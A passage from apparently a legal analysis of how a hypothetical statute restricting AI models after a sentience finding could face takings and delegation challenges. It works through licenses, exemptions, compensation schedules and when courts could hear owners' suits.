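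A license fits new systems best. Suppose that from 2028 a developer needs a license to deploy a powerful model, and each license requires the developer to give up the listed uses two years after a finding. The 2028 owner accepts these terms and may then sell its model. The government could compare the owner to Monsanto after 1978, though the owner would compare itself to the raisin growers in *Horne*.

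A five-year license issued in July 2028 would run until July 2033, 18 months after the ban begins. Unless the license terms allow a finding to restrict it sooner, the company could argue that the government had sold it permission to continue.

### Exemptions, declarations and promises to pay

Congress might exempt every model whose training began before January 2027, partly to avoid a claim by the 2025 owner. That claim is worth almost nothing if the owner retires the model by 2028. But the exemption gives the owner a reason to keep the old model. Suppose the owner spends $500 million in 2028 to update the exempt model instead of training a new one that the statute would cover. In 2031 Congress decides that the exempt model shows the same markers as the covered models, and repeals the exemption.

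The company now has a claim over the $500 million that it would not have had without the exemption, because it can say that it kept the model in reliance on Congress's promise not to regulate it. The strength of the claim would depend on the exemption's wording. If the exemption says only that "this Act does not apply" to older models, the government could compare it to the liability cap in *Concrete Pipe*, which Congress was free to lift. If it says that no federal rule will restrict those models until 2040, the company could compare itself to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. The statute should use the narrower wording, state that Congress may end the exemption, and define how much retraining turns an old model into a new one.

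A declaration about AI minds, like the one in the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, could cause a related problem. Suppose the sponsors of a welfare statute, to win votes, add a sentence declaring that no system existing in 2027 is sentient. Owners would quote that sentence against the government even though it promised them nothing. Sponsors could avoid this by writing that the Academies had not yet made a finding, which would be true and would leave the warning in place.

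A compensation procedure would let owners apply to an agency for payment, which is faster than a lawsuit, and would make it harder for them to argue that a judge should block the law. It would not make a taking less likely. The amount needs a limit because, if the statute promised to cover every loss, each owner with a 30 percent loss would receive $600 million, although the Constitution would probably require no payment. The 2031 owner would also have a reason to invest in uses that were about to become illegal.

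Congress could instead pay according to the date of the investment. For losses above 50 percent, it might cover the whole loss on investments made before 2027, half the loss on those made between enactment and the finding, and nothing on later ones. With 90 percent losses, the 2025 owner would receive $1.8 billion, the 2028 owner $900 million and the 2031 owner nothing. The 2028 owner could still sue for the other half, but would have less reason to risk a lawsuit. Actual payments would probably be far smaller than in this example, because few AI assets bought before 2027 would have much value left in 2032.

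### Which suits a court could hear, and when

Under the original statute, owners could sue after the signing, after the finding or after the ban begins.

| Date | Possible suit | Could a court decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The 2025 owner claims that enactment took its property | Perhaps, but it would probably dismiss the claim as premature or reject it |
| 2027 | The 2025 owner claims that the markers are too vague | Probably not yet |
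| 2030 | The 2025 or 2028 owner claims that the coming ban is a taking | Probably, unless the owner could still seek an exemption |
| 2030 | Either owner challenges the finding or the Academies' role | Probably |
| 2032 | Any of the three owners claims that the ban has taken its property | Yes, once it is clear how the ban applies |

In 2027, only the 2025 owner has property that the statute could affect, and it can still use its model as before. The owner would have a better chance in court if Congress added an immediate duty, such as publishing a welfare report, because it could challenge that duty at once on free speech grounds.

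In January 2030, the finding turns a possible ban into one with a fixed date. The 2028 owner can then argue, as Maritrans did about its barges, that a known deadline has shortened the life of its property. A court could probably decide the owner's claim two years before the ban begins.

Owners could also argue in 2030 that Congress may not let a private institution decide when a law takes effect. This argument could threaten the statute more than a takings claim would, since a court that agreed would probably block the ban instead of ordering payment. Congress could reduce the risk by having a federal official review the Academies' finding and decide whether to adopt it. Owners could then challenge the official's decision in court, including the evidence behind it. Neither argument depends on when the owner invested, so early notice would not help the government against them.

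By 2032, all three owners can bring claims over the ban's actual effect on them. Most would have little reason to if models and chips still lasted only as long as they do now. The 2025 owner would have retired its model four years earlier, and the 2028 owner a year earlier. The 2031 owner would have a large loss but a very weak argument about what it expected.

Filing deadlines affect how many owners sue early. Under the six-year federal limit, the 2025 owner has until January 2033, a year after the ban begins, to claim that enactment itself took its property. The owner can therefore wait to see whether the Academies make the finding and how much the ban costs. If California had enacted the same statute, the state's two-year limit would expire a year before the finding, and a cautious company might sue just to preserve its claim. Owners could face the same pressure under the federal statute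 if the Academies took until 2034 to reach their conclusion.
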